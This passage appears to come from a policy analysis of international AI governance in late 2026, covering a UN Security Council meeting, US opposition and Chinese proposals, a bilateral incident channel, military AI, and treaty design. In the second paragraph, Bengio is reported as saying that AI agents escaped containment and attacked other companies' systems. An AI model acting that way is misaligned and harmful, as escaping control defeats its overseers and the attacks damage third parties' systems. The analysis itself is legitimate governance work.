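Governments have so far not made access to chips depend on compliance or set a penalty for a breach in any of these texts. Those are the two parts of the design that would impose consequences on a violator.

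### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France called a Security Council meeting during the General Assembly's opening week. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, told the ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment and attacked other companies' systems over the summer, taking "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human." He called for licensing of frontier AI and rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice, saying the race is "the product of choices" they made.

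Sam Altman, who had promoted an IAEA for AI in 2023, argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He appealed to countries that "don't always like each other very much" to cooperate, as rivals had done over earlier technologies (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that Dario Amodei asked for common testing standards, stronger verification, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The ban would be a red line, and the other measures would give an agency most of what it needed to check compliance, but the list includes no penalty for violations.

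Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international regulatory framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The United States opposed a global regulatory body.

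### Why the United States refuses

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explained why the United States opposes global control of AI. According to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he saw no justification for pausing the technology or restricting it through new global structures, and he warned against letting international dialogue move towards global governance. He wanted each country to develop its own expertise and rules, and governments to share good practice. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" a year earlier.

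President Trump's main concern is that rules would slow development. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that AI is "almost completely good", though its bad elements need careful management, and that he opposes "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle it (Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

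These objections are stronger against an agency that licenses training everywhere than against a single ban with a way to check compliance. Trump himself proposed something of this kind in September 2025, when he told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an AI verification system. Amodei's proposed ban would fit this plan, so biological weapons may be the most promising place for negotiators to start. But in 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol that would have given the Convention inspectors.

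### What China proposes

China's official documents are much more supportive of an international body. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports UN discussions on creating an institution to govern AI. The initiative also supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and states that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, whatever their size or social system. In July 2025 China published an action plan on global governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. China is still "not opposed to international oversight" within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

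The 2023 initiative also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. China sees American export controls in much this way, and the same objections would apply to Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. China might therefore accept red lines and a UN agency while rejecting the penalty meant to make them effective. China also risks little by supporting UN oversight as long as the United States blocks it. An offer to admit foreign inspectors to a Chinese data centre would be a better test of its intentions, but none of these documents contains one.

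### What the two powers have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. A government could therefore stay silent about an escaped model without breaking the agreement.

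On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If their testers came to use similar methods, each government would find it easier to trust the other's results, and any later treaty would need that trust.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described their agreement on military AI in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version is narrower and might not cover a drone's choice of a single target. The Chinese report of the meeting, Xiong's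 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no agreement on military decisions.

Even the narrower version goes beyond the 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only nuclear weapons. Neither country has a way to check the other's compliance. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones, so the two governments are not yet using chips as a reward for cooperation on safety. Their leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

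### What countries without chips would gain

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so a ban on dangerous training would restrict them little at first. But they would be giving up the option of building such models later, so they would want something in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered reactors and know-how to states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agency could offer computing power, help with testing models, warnings of incidents and a say in writing the rules.

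Help with testing may be the easiest to provide, because an agency could offer it without giving anyone chips or model weights. A government without its own experts has to trust a foreign developer's assurances about a model that its hospitals and schools use. The September Call asks for access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation" in all regions.

Computing power is more expensive. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi announced $20 million to support Asia-Pacific cooperation in areas including digital technology and clean energy. The full amount would buy about 670 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

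The IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which signed the September Call, is a precedent for a larger scheme. The reserve opened in 2019 with $150 million from donors. A state that complies with safeguards can buy from it if its normal supplier cuts it off for political reasons. With the same budget, an AI agency could buy 5,000 H100 chips and rent them out under supervision, which would reassure countries that fear a wrongful embargo. However, the donors would have to keep paying to replace outdated chips.

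Sharing technology can also spread the danger. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. If the agency rented out computing power, it could suspend a customer who broke the rules, whereas Canada could not cut off India's use of the reactor once it was in India. But a country might feel no more independent relying on the agency's computers than on an American company's.

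### Old privileges in a new treaty

India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the exemption for five nuclear powers discriminatory. All five still have nuclear weapons, despite their promise to negotiate disarmament. Governments without frontier AI may fear a similar outcome, in which the countries that were first to develop it use safety rules to keep others from catching up.

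A training limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose would be fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey it too. But their companies could keep the best existing models, and both governments would have a veto in the Executive Council. A certification system would not officially privilege any state, but it could still favour the leaders in practice, since a large American company can afford safety cases, secure buildings and audits more easily than a new developer in Kenya.

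Limiting the treaty's initial duration could give weaker members some influence. The NPT originally ran for 25 years. When its parties made it permanent in 1995, states without nuclear weapons gave up their chance to make another extension depend on disarmament. An AI treaty that expired after ten years unless a majority renewed it would let weaker members withhold their votes if the leading AI states had not shared benefits or obeyed the limits themselves. But a violator could wait for the treaty to expire.

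Governments also have to decide who controls the agency. Reserved seats for the most advanced members, as on the IAEA's Board, would give the leading AI countries permanent influence. The Security Council has a similar problem. The Stimson Center observes that its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

One alternative is a double majority, which the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, uses when its members cannot agree. A decision then needs the support of 60 per cent of the participants and of donors who provide 60 per cent of the money. An AI agency could require a majority of all members and a majority of the states that lead in AI. If the second group were only the United States and China, each would have a veto. If it also included the chip suppliers Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, four of the six would be enough.

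The main danger from the agency itself would come from chip licensing, and Kratsios's phrase "centralized control" would describe that power fairly. Governments worried about misuse could start with inspections and keep the power to impose penalties themselves, but they would then have less protection against a violator with powerful allies.

### The deadline of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* set the end of 2026 as the deadline for an agreement. Governments will miss it, because less than four weeks remain and they have not agreed on a list of prohibitions. Even after states agree on a treaty, it usually takes time to enter into force. The NPT took 20 months after it opened for signature, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years.

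The September Call comes closest to the campaign's easier goal, a resolution or ministerial statement that would open the way to negotiations. National leaders signed it, and its proposal for an institution is more concrete than many observers would have expected a year earlier. But it contains no red lines or request to start treaty negotiations, so it only partly meets this goal. The General Assembly could still adopt a resolution without American consent, since no state has a veto there. Britain's compact would come in 2027 at the earliest, and its announced topics do not include a treaty.
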